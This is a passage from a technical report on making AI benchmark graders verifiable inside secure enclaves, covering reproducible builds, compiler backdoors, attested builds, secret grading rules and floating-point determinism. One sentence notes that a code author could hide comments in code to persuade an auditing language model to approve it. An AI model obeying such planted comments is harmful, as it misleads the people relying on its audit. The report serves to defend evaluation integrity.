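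Monzo stopped using `nitro-cli` to build images, partly because a change in Docker had broken its builds, and published a replacement that uses Nix and AWS's underlying libraries. In Imamura's experiment, one small enclave used Monzo's tool to rebuild another enclave's image in about seven seconds and got the same three PCRs. Monzo's images still include a Linux kernel and a start-up program that AWS supplies already compiled, so both parties will get the same PCR1 for these files without having built them from source.

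On TDX or SEV-SNP, the parties also need the exact firmware that the virtual machine starts with and a program that repeats the hardware's page-by-page hash calculation.

### Comparing the results

Each party now runs the whole recipe on its own machines, using its own archive, and the two compare measurements. A party that skipped the build and repeated the other's hash would only give up its own protection.

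If the measurements differ, a mismatch in PCR1 points to the kernel or start-up files, and a mismatch in PCR2 points to the application. The images contain no secrets, so the parties can exchange them and run diffoscope, a program that unpacks nested archives and shows which lines or bytes differ. A similar program, diffoci, compares container images directly. In one of Solarin's examples, diffoci traced the mismatch to three log files that the Linux package installer had left behind.

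The parties then have to correct the recipe and build again, even when the difference is obviously harmless. Dietrich and White's method of recognising equivalent packages can save a reviewer time, but two equivalent images still have different measurements.

Sometimes a third party, such as a regulator, will want assurance too. *Lila* (Malka and Engelen, 2026) presents a system in which independent builders sign statements linking the hash of a build recipe to the hash of its output. An experimental version has collected more than 150,000 reports for Nix packages. A regulator could build the grader from its recipe and sign such a statement, or rely on statements from several builders who have no stake in the score.

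### Dockerfiles, Nix, Guix and Bazel

The recipe above uses a Dockerfile because most developers know the format, but making Docker builds reproducible takes a lot of discipline. Other tools enforce more of the rules automatically.

| Tool | What it fixes | What the parties still have to handle |
|---|---|---|
| Dockerfile | The order of steps, and the base image if the recipe gives its digest | Package versions, network access, timestamps, logs |
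| Nix | All declared inputs, downloads by hash, network access, file timestamps | Randomness in compilers, some machine details, trust in prebuilt packages |
| Guix | Much the same as Nix | Much the same as Nix |
| Bazel | The declared inputs of each step, and downloads if the recipe gives their hashes | The compiler and system libraries, network access during steps |

Nix builds each package from a recipe that declares every input, including the compiler. It runs the recipe in a sandbox that contains only those inputs, and it allows a download only if the recipe gives the file's hash. Guix works the same way but uses a different language for its recipes. Bazel, Google's tool for building large bodies of code, also tracks the inputs of each step, but by default it looks for a C compiler already installed on the machine. Two parties with different compilers could therefore get different files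 from the same recipe. They can prevent this by declaring the same compiler as an input.

Nix did far better than Docker in rebuild tests. In their 2025 study, Malka and colleagues rebuilt 709,816 Nix packages from 2017 to 2023. More than 99% still built, compared with 72% in their Docker study. Apart from the dip in 2020, between 69% and 91% were identical to the originals, and dates written into the files caused about 15% of the mismatches. Their follow-up, *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026), found that the share of identical packages rose from 35% in the earliest years to 93% in 2024. Nix worked on the same principle throughout, so the principle alone can't explain the improvement. An image may contain dozens of packages, and a single mismatch changes its hash, so even a 93% rate doesn't guarantee that two parties will get the same hash.

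Nix normally saves time by downloading finished packages from a public cache. Two parties could therefore run the same command, receive the same files, and mistake the matching hashes for proof that their builds agree. They need to turn the cache off or accept its operators as part of the trusted computing base. The 2025 study also used the cache, fetching each package's dependencies and rebuilding only the package itself, so its figures don't show how often a whole image built from scratch would match.

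Nix gives little protection if it is used carelessly. Intel used Nix in an official build of the enclaves that sign SGX attestation reports, but Trail of Bits found that the build ran in an unpinned Docker image and downloaded a precompiled installer without checking its hash.

For a script with three pure-Python packages, a careful Dockerfile is probably good enough. Nix seems better for anything larger, and it can also list everything that went into an image. Monzo used this to confirm that one of its enclave images didn't contain the backdoored versions of the compression tool xz.

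### When both parties have the same bad compiler

Matching hashes are good evidence that neither party tampered with its own build, but they can't reveal a problem in the inputs both parties shared. The xz backdoor of 2024 depended on a file in the project's release archive that was not in its public repository. Debian regularly rebuilds its packages to check for tampering, but Benedetti and colleagues explain that it missed the backdoor because its rebuilds started from the same release archive.

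Compilers are the hardest case. A compiler turns the Python interpreter's C source into machine code. Suppose the compiler recognises that source and adds instructions that make certain unequal numbers compare as equal. If both parties use that compiler, they will get the same bad file and the same hash. They could read every line of the interpreter's source without finding anything wrong.

Reading the compiler's source might not help either, as Ken Thompson showed in his 1984 Turing Award lecture. Developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older version of it. Thompson described an attacker adding two pieces of code to a compiler's source. The first inserts a backdoor whenever the compiler processes a chosen program, such as the one that checks passwords. The second inserts both pieces whenever the compiler processes its own source. The attacker compiles this version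 once, then deletes both pieces from the source. Anyone who then uses the compromised compiler to build a new one from the clean source gets a compiler that still contains both pieces.

David A. Wheeler's *diverse double-compiling* can detect this attack with the help of a second, unrelated compiler. Call the suspect compiler A, its source S and the unrelated compiler T. Writing A(S) for the file that A produces from S, the test is:

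```
B1 = T(S)
B2 = B1(S)
Does B2 equal A(S)?
```

B1 will differ from A because T generates different machine code. But B1 should implement S, and so should A if it has not been tampered with. Given S as input, they should therefore produce the same output, so B2 and A(S) should be identical. If A contains Thompson's trap, A(S) will contain it too, but B2 won't. T can be slow and can even have backdoors, as long as they don't affect how it compiles S. The test works only if the compiler is deterministic, and it won't detect a backdoor written openly in S.

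Another remedy is to avoid starting from any large compiled file. StageX, a Linux distribution that Brousseau's company Turnkey uses and sponsors, starts from 387 bytes of assembly, few enough for a person to check by hand. That code builds a slightly more capable tool, which builds the next, and so on up to modern compilers and the rest of the system. Several parties sign the resulting packages. StageX also includes a Nitro enclave kernel built this way, which could replace AWS's precompiled one. According to Trail of Bits, Nix's package collection has a similarly small starting point, but users benefit only if they build everything from source.

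Two companies comparing scores on a commercial benchmark probably need neither remedy. An attacker would have to corrupt a compiler that thousands of other people use before the companies chose it. The companies can make this even harder by picking a compiler released before they began negotiating.

The risk is greater if one party makes the compiler or the base image, or can influence the company that does. Governments checking each other's compliance with an AI treaty would have the best reason to worry, because an intelligence agency could plant something years in advance. For them, building from a tiny seed seems more useful than diverse double-compiling, which tests one compiler at a time. They would still have to trust the computers that run the build, so each side should use its own, preferably with processors from a different manufacturer.

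## What happens when the build cannot be reproduced or the source must stay secret?

Two parties can compare rebuilt graders only if both can read the source and the build gives each of them the same file. Some graders' source is kept secret because it would reveal the answers. Far more programs have builds that produce different files, usually by accident. In either case, an enclave can do the build and sign a record of it. The parties then have to trust more hardware, so they should first find out whether they can repair the build.

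### Why outsiders can't rebuild most enclaves

Wilde and colleagues drew the 115 enclave projects they examined from 232 entries in a public list of open-source SGX software and 35 products in the Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud marketplaces. They kept active projects that ran in an enclave or supplied code for one, and dropped any product that a customer could buy only after talking to the vendor. Only 27 of the 115 offered both the source code and the reference value needed for a rebuild test.

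Two of the 27 would not compile because a dependency was no longer available. Seven produced the published measurement when the researchers followed the public instructions, and three more did so once the developers had supplied missing details. Most attempts still failed, but the total success rate of 37% (ten of 27) is probably a better guide for two parties who share their source than the 8.7% for the whole sample.

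All ten successes were among the 84 non-academic projects, where the rate varied with the build system:

| Main build system | Projects | Reproduced | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto (a tool for building custom Linux systems) | 7 | 3 | 42.9% |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 | 22.2% |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 | 18.2% |
| None specified | 57 | 3 | 5.3% |

The differences are statistically significant (p = 0.012), but the top row has only seven projects, and a team that chooses Nix probably cares about reproducibility already. The type of chip made no significant difference (p = 0.099). Four of the 14 commercial SEV-SNP projects achieved reproducibility for a whole virtual machine, although one developer told the researchers that nobody could realistically guarantee it.

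Wilde and colleagues found the cause of the failure in nine projects, and in several of them the instructions had left something out. Microsoft's CCF, a framework for decentralised applications, gave the right measurement for SGX only when the researchers built it in a folder with the same path as on Microsoft's build server. The instructions for Gramine named Ubuntu 22.04, but its developers had built the official release on Debian 11, with particular dependencies, compiler flags and environment variables. Two parties who run their grader under Gramine would have to specify all of these in their own build instructions.

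The details needed to reproduce a build can also be lost for good. The developers of Ternoa, a blockchain project, no longer knew every dependency that had gone into their release. For Mystikos, a system for running Linux programs in SGX, the researchers recovered the original folder path from the published file but still got a different hash. The hash also changed with the format of the disk they built on.

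Other projects put secrets or certificates into the build. Secret Network is a blockchain for private contracts. Its developers say that nobody else can reproduce its SGX enclave because they sign it with a secret key. Users can read the source, but they have to trust the developers that the enclave was built from it. Nginx-SGX and MongoDB-SGX, enclave versions of a popular web server and database, generate a new security certificate during every build. The measurement covers the certificate, so every build has a different measurement.

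Secret Network has since released a version for virtual machines, and the researchers reproduced its SEV-SNP measurement. On TDX, MRTD and one run-time register matched, but the other three run-time registers didn't, and the researchers could not find out why. An evaluator who compared only MRTD would have missed these mismatches.

### Keeping secrets out of the image

A grader's image should not contain keys or certificates, just as it should not contain the secret answers. Including them would prevent the other party from computing the measurement, and the host could read them anyway before loading the image.

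Secrets should enter the enclave only after attestation. The enclave starts without any, generates a key pair in its protected memory, and puts a hash of the public key in the report data. Each party checks the report and then encrypts its secrets with the public key. The key pair is new in every session, but the measurement stays the same because the enclave generates the pair after launch.

This also works for secrets that a build needs. AWS's *Verify enclave counterparties with reproducible builds and cryptographic attestation* describes how Fireblocks, a company that secures digital assets, uses one enclave to build others. The builder enclave must prove its measurement to a store of secrets before it receives the signing key for a build. It also builds a commit only if several maintainers have signed it. Two rivals could use the same rule to require signatures from both of them.

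### What reproducibility costs

Wilde and colleagues interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects to find out why reproducible enclaves are so rare. Only one treated reproducibility as a priority, while eight gave it little or no priority. Seven took the word to mean that someone else could run the software and get similar results, not that they could reproduce the build. Half complained that they had limited control over the build environment, sometimes because another team ran it.

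The one developer who did make reproducible builds a priority uses them as a selling point. This developer said that customers call them important until they learn what checking involves, and then are satisfied with a ticked box on a checklist. Rivals in a grading session have much better reasons to check than these customers do.

One team assigned an employee to the problem for five or six weeks, and another estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years. Their programs were larger than a Python grader, which should take less work. Half of the interviewees were academics, whose enclaves are often prototypes, so the interviews may understate how much commercial teams care. But commercial projects didn't do well in the rebuild test either.

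### Letting an enclave do the build

Sometimes fixing the build isn't practical, for example when a grader needs a large compiled library that nobody has managed to build deterministically. The parties then need other evidence that the file came from the source they read. An ordinary build server can't provide it. In 2020, attackers broke into the build server of SolarWinds, which makes network management software, and added malicious code during the build. The source repository was unchanged, so reading it would not have revealed the malicious code.

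Hugenroth, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Builds*, propose running the build inside an enclave that signs a statement of what went in and what came out:

1. The host starts a new enclave from a public builder image with a known measurement.
2. A small supervisor program inside the enclave opens a sandbox, an isolated area for the build.
3. The sandbox downloads the source and build instructions and reports their commit hash to the supervisor, which accepts only one such hash per build.
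4. The build runs in the sandbox.
5. The sandbox reports the hash of the finished file.
6. The supervisor requests an attestation report that covers the builder's measurement, the commit hash and the file's hash.
7. The host publishes the report in a public log that nobody can alter unnoticed, and the enclave shuts down.

Anyone who receives the file can check the signature and compare the three values with the builder they trust, the source they read and the file they hold. If the file is an enclave image, they can then calculate its measurement without building anything.

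The sandbox is necessary because a build runs the project's own code. Without it, a malicious build script could tamper with the supervisor to replace the recorded commit hash with that of a legitimate version. The supervisor therefore gets the hash before any project code runs, and the sandbox prevents that code from accessing the record.

A hostile script could still download a different grader during the build. The report would then be accurate but misleading, since the commit would contain only the instruction to download it. Hugenroth and colleagues allow network access during a build, assuming the project pins its dependencies. Two rivals should still lock every dependency by hash and build offline, as they would for a reproducible build. With an attestable build, they don't have to track down timestamps, stray logs and other harmless differences.

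Building inside an enclave adds a modest amount of time. In a prototype that uses Nitro enclaves, the builder took 42 seconds on average to start. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to build 11 programs, including the Linux kernel, the Clang compiler and five Debian packages that were still unreproducible. The builds took 1 hour 34 minutes in total, 14% longer than the 1 hour 22 minutes they took outside an enclave. A more strongly isolated sandbox raised the total to 2 hours 14 minutes, 62% longer than outside an enclave. Projects that already used GitHub's build service typically needed fewer than ten lines of changes. For a small Python grader, most of the added time would be the 42-second startup.

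### What the parties have to trust instead

With an attestable build, the parties trust the hardware that ran the build. They already trust similar hardware to run the grader, so the kind of trust is the same, but it extends to another machine and an earlier period, when the other side may not have been watching.

Someone with physical access to the build machine may be able to forge its attestation reports. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) cites TEE.fail, an attack that can extract the keys that sign these reports by tapping the connection between processor and memory, using equipment costing less than $1,000. A model owner that hosted the builder in its own offices could use such an attack to forge a build record months before the session. The paper therefore recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, such as a cloud provider.

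If a flaw found after the session leads the manufacturer to withdraw its approval of the firmware that a builder used, the old build record no longer passes verification, and someone has to build the grader again. A reproducible build will give the same measurement, so a new record can replace the old one. Otherwise the measurement will probably be different. A company can deal with that by deploying the new version, but two parties with an old score can't change which file produced it. They would lose their evidence of where the grader came from, even if the machine that did the grading was sound.

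Parties who can reproduce a build may still want it run in enclaves. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest running the same reproducible build in enclaves from several manufacturers. If the output files match, a verifier needs only one manufacturer to be honest and doesn't have to know which. This would suit governments that distrust each other's chip suppliers.

Every attestable build also depends on a reference value for the builder. Another enclave could build the builder, but that enclave would need a reference value too. Hugenroth and colleagues conclude that the first builder image should come from a reproducible build that starts from as little existing code as possible. Fireblocks makes its first image on a secured machine with no network connection. This method may satisfy Fireblocks, but a rival would have to trust whoever controlled the machine.

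*Zero-knowledge proofs*, which show mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, could remove the need for both rebuilding and trusted hardware. *Verifiable Provenance of Software Artifacts with Zero-Knowledge Compilation* (2026) studies using them to prove that a particular compiler produced a particular file. Imamura considers them impractical for whole software builds because larger computations take more computing power to prove.

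### What Kettle adds

Attested builds are beginning to appear in working tools. *Hardware-Attested Nix Builds* (Arni, December 2025) reports that the build service garnix ran what might be the first attested build with Nix. *Kettle* (Arko and Asad, 2026) describes an open-source tool that builds software in SEV-SNP or TDX virtual machines. The signatures on its reports trace back to AMD or Intel, whereas the earlier Nitro prototype relied on AWS.

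Kettle writes a detailed record of each build, listing the source commit, the dependencies, the compiler and build tools, and the hashes of the finished files. It then fills the report data as follows:

report data = SHA-256(build record) ‖ random number from the requester

The chip's signature therefore covers the whole record, and if any entry were changed, the hashes would no longer match. Kettle also arranges the hashes of the inputs in a tree, so a builder can prove that one dependency was present without listing the others. An evaluator could show that a grader used the agreed version of SymPy while keeping the names of its private packages secret.

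The larger advance is that the first builder image is reproducible in each release of Kettle. It comes from StageX, the Linux distribution that starts from a tiny seed. Each party can rebuild the Kettle image once, compute its measurement, and use that measurement to check any number of graders, which don't have to be reproducible themselves. This could save a great deal of work for a service with hundreds of graders. Two rivals with one small script would gain little, since they would have to reproduce a whole virtual-machine image to avoid reproducing a much simpler container.

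Kettle can also build secret source code, which enters the virtual machine only after attestation, like any other secret. The owner sends it through an encrypted connection that ends inside the machine, so the host never receives the code unencrypted.

Kettle writes its record in the same virtual machine that runs the project's build scripts, without an inner sandbox like the one in Hugenroth and colleagues' design, so a hostile script might be able to interfere with the record. Both parties can look for such an attack if they can read the scripts, but when the source is secret, only its owner can look, and the owner may be the attacker. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox, and rivals should probably wait for it before relying on Kettle for secret graders.

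### When the grader contains the answers

An evaluator may have good reasons to hide a grader's source. The source might contain a rule that accepts "4.2" and "21/5" for question 17, a list of key points an essay must mention, or hidden tests for a programming task. A model owner who read these could train the next model on them. The double-blind pilot on a Google model used redacted code and a guest operating system that outsiders could not reproduce.

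An attested build of secret source shows the model owner that the grader came from source with a certain hash. But the owner still doesn't know what that source does. It could, for example, mark every answer wrong. The evaluator can address this by separating the secrets from the code, having an enclave check the code, or letting a third party read it.

#### Moving the secrets into data

The evaluator can often rewrite the grader as a general program that reads its rules from a file. Both parties then read, build and measure the program as usual, and only the file stays secret. An entry in the file might look like this:

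```
{"question": 17, "accept": ["4.2", "21/5"], "tolerance": 1e-6}
```

Before the session, the evaluator publishes a *commitment* to the file of grading rules, which is a hash of the file together with a long random string called a salt. After attestation, the evaluator sends the file and the salt to the enclave, and the grader starts only if they match the commitment. This prevents the evaluator from changing the rules after seeing how the model performs. The salt prevents the model owner from discovering the rules by hashing likely guesses until one matches.

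The method works only if the rules file has a restricted format. If the file could contain Python, the evaluator could put the whole grader in it, and the public program would only run that code. With a restricted format, the evaluator can do little that it couldn't already do by falsifying the reference answers, which it writes. The public program can also set limits, for example by rejecting any tolerance above `1e-6`.

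Even restricted rules can leak information about the model's outputs. An evaluator who sees the verdict on each question could write a rule that accepts any response containing a certain phrase, and learn from the verdict whether the phrase was there. Releasing only the total score makes this much harder.

#### Proving properties of secret code

Some graders are hard to split this way, perhaps because the method of comparison is itself a trade secret. Researchers proposed *property-based attestation* in 2004 for cases where a verifier needs to know what a program does but not exactly which program it is. Imamura's paper adapts the idea to private code by using two enclaves, a builder and an auditor, that both run public programs.

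The evaluator gives its secret source S and build settings C to both enclaves. The builder compiles the source and signs a certificate that includes *m*, the measurement of the finished grader. The auditor runs agreed checks on the source and signs a certificate with the results. Writing H for a hash function, the model owner receives:

```
Build certificate:  H(S), H(C), m
Audit certificate:  H(S), H(C), audit settings, results
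Grading report:     m
```

The owner, who never sees the source or the finished file, first checks that the two certificates came from the genuine builder and auditor. If H(S) and H(C) match in both, the auditor checked the source that the builder compiled. If *m* in the build certificate equals *m* in the grading report, the compiled grader ran in the session.

Imamura tested the auditor on Python code in an SGX enclave. The auditor checked the script's syntax, ran Bandit (a tool that looks for common security mistakes), and signed the results together with the script's hash. The experiment stopped at producing the audit certificate, so it didn't test the full chain.

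The value of such a certificate depends on the checks. Bandit might catch a grader that executes text from a model's answers, but it would pass one that accepts 10,001 for 10,000, because a tolerance of `1e-4` isn't a security mistake. A formal proof would give a much stronger guarantee. The auditor can accept a secret proof as an extra input and check it, so an evaluator could in principle prove that its grader never accepts a number outside the agreed tolerance. But writing such a proof for a program that uses SymPy would be very hard.

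A language model could check for a wider range of problems. *πCreds* (2026) describes a model in an enclave that audits private code and ties its findings to the code's hash. In a small demonstration, the model found a password-like key and a database vulnerability in a toy web server. A model could also look for unfair grading rules, but the code's author might hide comments in the code that persuade the model to approve it.

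Imamura points out that a developer can run many audits and show only the favourable ones. The model owner should therefore specify the checks in advance and reject any others. A hash can also reveal secret source code. If the model owner can guess all of the source except one short answer, it can try possible answers until the hash matches. An audit of the script alone does not cover libraries that the grader loads when it runs, such as SymPy, so these need a separate measurement.

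#### Letting somebody else read the code

The parties can also appoint a reviewer, such as a regulator or a security company, to read the source under a confidentiality agreement. The reviewer builds the grader, or checks the record of an attested build, and signs a statement that gives the measurement and describes what the grader does. Hugenroth and colleagues suggest publishing signed audits in the same log as build records, where auditors could link each audit to a particular commit and review standard.

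A competent reviewer can answer questions that Bandit can't, such as whether the rule for question 17 is fair. But the model owner has to trust that the review was careful. Imamura notes that in older forms of property-based attestation, a third party's signature proved only that it had signed, not that it had inspected anything. The evaluator also has to trust the reviewer not to leak the answers. Two companies can probably find a reviewer they both accept, but rival governments may not. With an automatic audit, neither government needs to show its code to another person.

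For most graders, moving the secrets into data is the best choice because both parties can still read all the code that applies them. If some code has to stay secret, a reviewer seems more useful than today's automatic checks, which are better at finding security flaws than unfair rules. The evaluator should keep that code as small as possible, so the reviewer has less to read and the model owner less to take on trust.

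## Why can the same grader code give different verdicts, and how is that prevented?

A matching measurement proves which grader ran, but the same file can still give different verdicts on different machines, or on the same machine at different times. The parties test the grader on public examples before the session, and they want those results to hold inside the enclave. One of the parties may also host the machine. The host can't read the answers, but it usually decides how much processor time and memory the enclave gets, so it has some control over the score if the verdicts depend on either.

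### Rounding and the order of addition

Computers store most fractional numbers in *floating point*, a binary form of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Python's ordinary floating-point numbers use *double precision*, which has 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The number 0.1 has no exact binary form, just as 1/3 has no exact decimal form, so the computer stores the nearest number it can. *When Double Rounding is Correct* (Saiki, Zorn and colleagues, 2026) explains that every number format leaves gaps between the values it can represent. When a result falls in a gap, the computer rounds it to one of the two neighbouring values.

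Since every step can round, the order of the steps matters:

```
(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3   gives   0.6000000000000001
0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)   gives   0.6
```

If the reference answer is 0.6 and the relative tolerance is `1e-16`, a grader rejects the first result and accepts the second. With a more typical tolerance of `1e-6`, it accepts both.

A looser tolerance doesn't remove the problem, though, because every tolerance has an edge. Answers land exactly on the edge more often than chance would suggest, since people and models round to a few decimal places. Suppose the reference answer is 1, the tolerance is `1e-6` and the model answers 0.999999. The answer is off by exactly one millionth, so it should just pass. Here are two ways to write the test in Python:

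```
abs(0.999999 - 1) <= 1e-6 * 1    gives   False
0.999999 >= 1 - 1e-6 * 1         gives   True
```

The first line computes the difference as 1.0000000000287557e-06, which is slightly too large. A programmer tidying the code could replace one line with the other and believe nothing had changed. A compiler may make a similar change if the programmer lets it rearrange arithmetic, for example with GCC's `-ffast-math` option.

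Libraries that add up long lists also rearrange sums to save time. Many processors can add several pairs of numbers at once. *Randompack* (Jónasson, 2026) gives the number of simultaneous double-precision additions as two on ARM processors with NEON, four on Intel and AMD processors with AVX2, and eight on those with AVX-512. A library that keeps one running total for each simultaneous addition will add the same list in a different order on each of these three kinds of processor.

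### What IEEE 754 requires

Nearly all modern processors follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic. It requires addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots to be *correctly rounded*, meaning that the result must equal the exact answer rounded once. Only one result is correct for a given way of rounding, so an Intel chip and an ARM chip will always get the same result for 0.1 + 0.2. They will also get the same result for a long calculation if they do the same steps in the same order.

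The standard also requires correct rounding for the *fused multiply-add* (FMA), a single instruction that calculates *a* × *b* + *c*. It only recommends correct rounding for exponentials, logarithms, sines and similar functions. Programs get these functions from a mathematical library, and the libraries differ. *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions in Single, Double, Double Extended, and Quadruple Precision* (Gladman, Innocente and colleagues, 2025) compares 13 of them, measuring errors in *ulps* (units in the last place), where one ulp is the gap between neighbouring numbers. A correctly rounded result is never off by more than half an ulp. For powers in double precision, the largest errors it reports are 0.523 ulps in the GNU C library, which most Linux systems use, and 636 ulps in OpenLibm.

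Even 636 ulps affects only about the thirteenth significant digit, so it rarely matters to a grader. But elsewhere, small differences have led to missed collisions at the Large Hadron Collider and brain-imaging results that other researchers could not reproduce, according to Gladman and colleagues.

Correct rounding is hard for these functions because nobody can tell in advance how many digits a library must calculate. Suppose a library rounds logarithms to three digits, and one logarithm begins 1.2350000. The library must keep calculating digits until one shows whether the true value is above or below 1.235, and so whether to round to 1.24 or 1.23. *Correctly Rounded Functions For Vector Applications* (Anderson, Cornea and colleagues, 2026) traces the solutions. In 1991, Abraham Ziv proposed recalculating with more and more digits until the answer was clear, which could be extremely slow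 for some inputs. Jean-Michel Muller, Vincent Lefèvre and others later found the hardest inputs for many functions, so programmers now know how many digits are always enough for those functions.

### One file, two results

A fused multiply-add (FMA) instruction rounds once, after the addition, while a separate multiplication and addition round twice. For example, suppose a computer keeps three significant decimal digits and calculates 1.23 × 1.23 − 1.51. In two steps, it rounds 1.5129 to 1.51, subtracts, and gets 0. With an FMA, it subtracts 1.51 from 1.5129 and gets 0.0029. Both results comply with IEEE 754, which specifies the result of each instruction but leaves the choice of instructions to the compiler.

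*Lessons Learned on the Path to Guaranteeing the Error Bound* (Fallin and Burtscher, 2024) describes this problem in a program that compresses scientific data. The program checks whether each value stays within an error limit, much as a grader checks a tolerance. The CPU and GPU compilers made different choices about FMAs, so the two versions could produce different compressed files. Fallin and Burtscher turned FMAs off with the options `-mno-fma` and `-fmad=false`. They also found a logarithm that came out as 88.5 on a GPU and 88.4999… on a CPU, a difference large enough to change the result of rounding to a whole number. They replaced the library's logarithm and power functions with their own, which were less accurate but gave the same results everywhere because they used only integer operations and basic arithmetic.

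A compiler upgrade can also make the same code give different results. In *Wrong optimization in icx when using arch-consistency*, a post on Intel's user forum, Frank_R_1 reported that two builds of a program had given identical results for years. After an upgrade, the builds called different versions of the logarithm function, and their results no longer matched. The option `-fp-model=strict` made them match again.

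Comparing hashes will generally reveal differences like these, because different compiler choices produce different files, but it won't reveal choices the program makes while running. According to Gladman and colleagues, the GNU C library and Intel's mathematical library check which processor they are on and select code to suit it, such as a version that uses FMAs. A few instructions, such as the one for approximate reciprocals, also give different results on Intel and AMD chips. For one input in a format slightly longer than double precision, the GNU C library's function for e^*x* − 1 gave results that differed in the last digit between the two makes of chip. A grader that called this function would have the same measurement on both chips.

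A dishonest host could try to exploit this, because hosts can usually hide processor features from a virtual machine and so influence which version of a function the library selects. But the host would gain very little, since the differences in results are so small that they would change the verdict only for answers almost exactly on the edge of the tolerance. Time limits, discussed below, give the host a much better opportunity.

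The Python grader in this report is less likely than most programs to give different results on different machines. Python carries out `*` and `+` as separate steps instead of fusing them, so the tolerance check gives the same result on any modern processor. When SymPy needs a numerical value, it normally uses mpmath, which represents numbers with integers. Results could still differ if the grader calls functions such as `math.log` and `math.sin`, which use the C library, or compiled packages such as NumPy. A grader might need one of these to compare an answer of "ln 2 / 3" with 0.231.

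### Correctly rounded libraries

If every function were correctly rounded, a library would return the same result whichever version of the code it selected. Much of the progress towards correct rounding comes from CORE-MATH, a project at the French research institute Inria that writes correctly rounded functions for other libraries to adopt.

The work is nearly finished for *single precision*, a shorter format with about seven decimal digits. A function of one single-precision number has about four billion possible inputs, few enough to test them all. By August 2025, Gladman and colleagues could name a library with a seemingly correctly rounded version of every single-precision function they tested, apart from the Bessel functions used in physics. This doesn't help an ordinary Python grader because Python calculates in double precision. A function of one double-precision number has nearly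 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, so researchers can search for errors but can't rule them out by testing.

Correct rounding is becoming more widely available in double precision too. In February, *Accuracy of Mathematical Functions* (Zimmermann, 2026) reported that at least one library had a correctly rounded version of every one-input function in the 1999 C standard except arctangent, cosh, sinh and tanh. Version 2.43 of the GNU C Library had added correctly rounded versions of seven functions in January, including the gamma and error functions. Version 2.44 added cosh, sinh and tanh in July, according to *The GNU C Library version 2.44 is now available, fixes 3 CVEs* (Coopersmith, 2026). These additions must be mainly for double precision, because all ten functions were already correctly rounded in single precision. That would leave only arctangent from Zimmermann's list.

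The two announcements do not name exponentials, logarithms, sines or powers among the correctly rounded functions, and these are the functions a grader is most likely to call. In version 2.42, their largest known errors in double precision were between 0.51 and 0.53 ulps, so they give the correctly rounded result almost every time, but not always. Version 2.44 also fixed a bug that made the library's own FMA function return wrong results, even though IEEE 754 requires that function to be correctly rounded.

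The LLVM compiler project's C library aims for correct rounding in every function. In the 2025 comparison, all of its double-precision functions seemed to be correctly rounded except the power function and the two-input arctangent, but it still lacked several functions, such as arcsine.

Anderson and colleagues at Intel describe correctly rounded versions of 19 single-precision functions that process many numbers at once. On average, these ran at 42% of the speed of Intel's less accurate versions. For double precision, they had only experimental versions of two functions, a logarithm and a power of two. In October, Intel (2026) added a compiler option that selects correctly rounded functions. According to Zimmermann's August update, users of Intel's library can also call `cr_log` in place of `log`. The less accurate functions are still the default, so parties who rely on Intel's library have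 to choose the correctly rounded ones explicitly.

The next revision of IEEE 754, planned for 2029, might require correct rounding for these functions. Until then, a grader that needs logarithms has to get repeatable results some other way.

### Choosing the arithmetic

The best remedy is to avoid floating point entirely. Python's `Fraction` type stores a number as one whole number divided by another, and its arithmetic never rounds. It gives the right verdict on the earlier example:

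```
from fractions import Fraction
x, k, t = Fraction("0.999999"), Fraction("1"), Fraction("1e-6")
abs(x - k) <= t * abs(k)         gives   True
```

Without the quotation marks, `Fraction(1e-6)` converts the nearest floating-point number, which is slightly less than one millionth, so the grader rejects the answer. The same thing happens if the tolerance comes from a JSON settings file, because Python reads decimal numbers in JSON as floating point. The script can avoid this by loading the file with `json.loads(text, parse_float=Fraction)`.

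Fractions are enough for most questions with a numerical answer, because both the answer and the reference are usually whole numbers, decimals or ratios.

Python's `decimal` type is the second choice. It works directly on decimal strings, to a precision the programmer sets, and does the arithmetic in software, so the processor model doesn't affect the result. It rounds when it divides, but it provides correctly rounded exponentials and logarithms, which fractions can't represent. It has no sine or cosine functions.

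For answers that involve π, roots or trigonometric functions, the grader can calculate with *intervals*. Instead of one approximate number, interval arithmetic gives a lower and an upper bound that are certain to contain the true value. The grader can use more digits until the bounds settle the question, much as Ziv's method does for rounding:

```
for digits in (30, 60, 120, 240):
    low, high = bounds on |x - k| - t*|k|
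    if high <= 0:  return "correct"
    if low > 0:    return "incorrect"
return "undecided"
```

mpmath includes interval arithmetic and builds its bounds from whole numbers, so the verdict should be the same on any processor. The programmer has to check that mpmath's interval version covers every function the grader needs.

If a grader depends on a compiled library that the parties can't easily replace, they should make the library run the same code on every machine. Jónasson did this for a random-number library by including OpenLibm for logarithms and exponentials and compiling with options such as `-ffp-contract=off`, which stops the compiler from creating fused multiply-adds (FMAs). The results were identical to the last bit on Apple, Windows and several Linux systems with four different compilers. OpenLibm is among the less accurate libraries in Gladman and colleagues' tables, but repeatability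 only requires it to make the same errors everywhere.

Parties who keep the GNU C library can turn off much of its processor-specific code by using one of its start-up settings, called tunables, to make it ignore chosen processor features. They can set this tunable in the Dockerfile with the environment variable `GLIBC_TUNABLES`. Version 2.44 can also read tunables from a file built into the image, `/etc/tunables.conf`. According to Coopersmith's announcement, the settings and the file's format may change between releases. Tunables affect only the GNU C library, so NumPy and other compiled packages need their own settings.

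The last resort is for the parties to agree on one processor model. This needs no code changes, but the launch measurement doesn't identify the processor, so they need other evidence of which model ran the grader. Anyone repeating the grading years later will also have to find a processor of that model.

### The "undecided" verdict

A grader that can return only "correct" or "incorrect" must return one of them even when its arithmetic can't determine which is right, and the result may then depend on the machine. Adding a third verdict, "undecided", gives the grader a result to return in those cases.

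The interval check will rarely need to return "undecided" when there is a tolerance. If the reference answer is π and the model gives a decimal, the answer can't lie exactly on the edge of the tolerance, because the edge is an irrational number. Enough digits will always show which side the answer is on, and 240 will almost certainly be enough. When the grader requires exact equality, intervals can prove that two expressions differ, but they can't prove that √2 + √3 and √(5 + 2√6) are equal, because the bounds on their difference narrow around zero without ever excluding every other value. For that, the grader needs SymPy's symbolic algebra, and it should return "undecided" if SymPy fails too.

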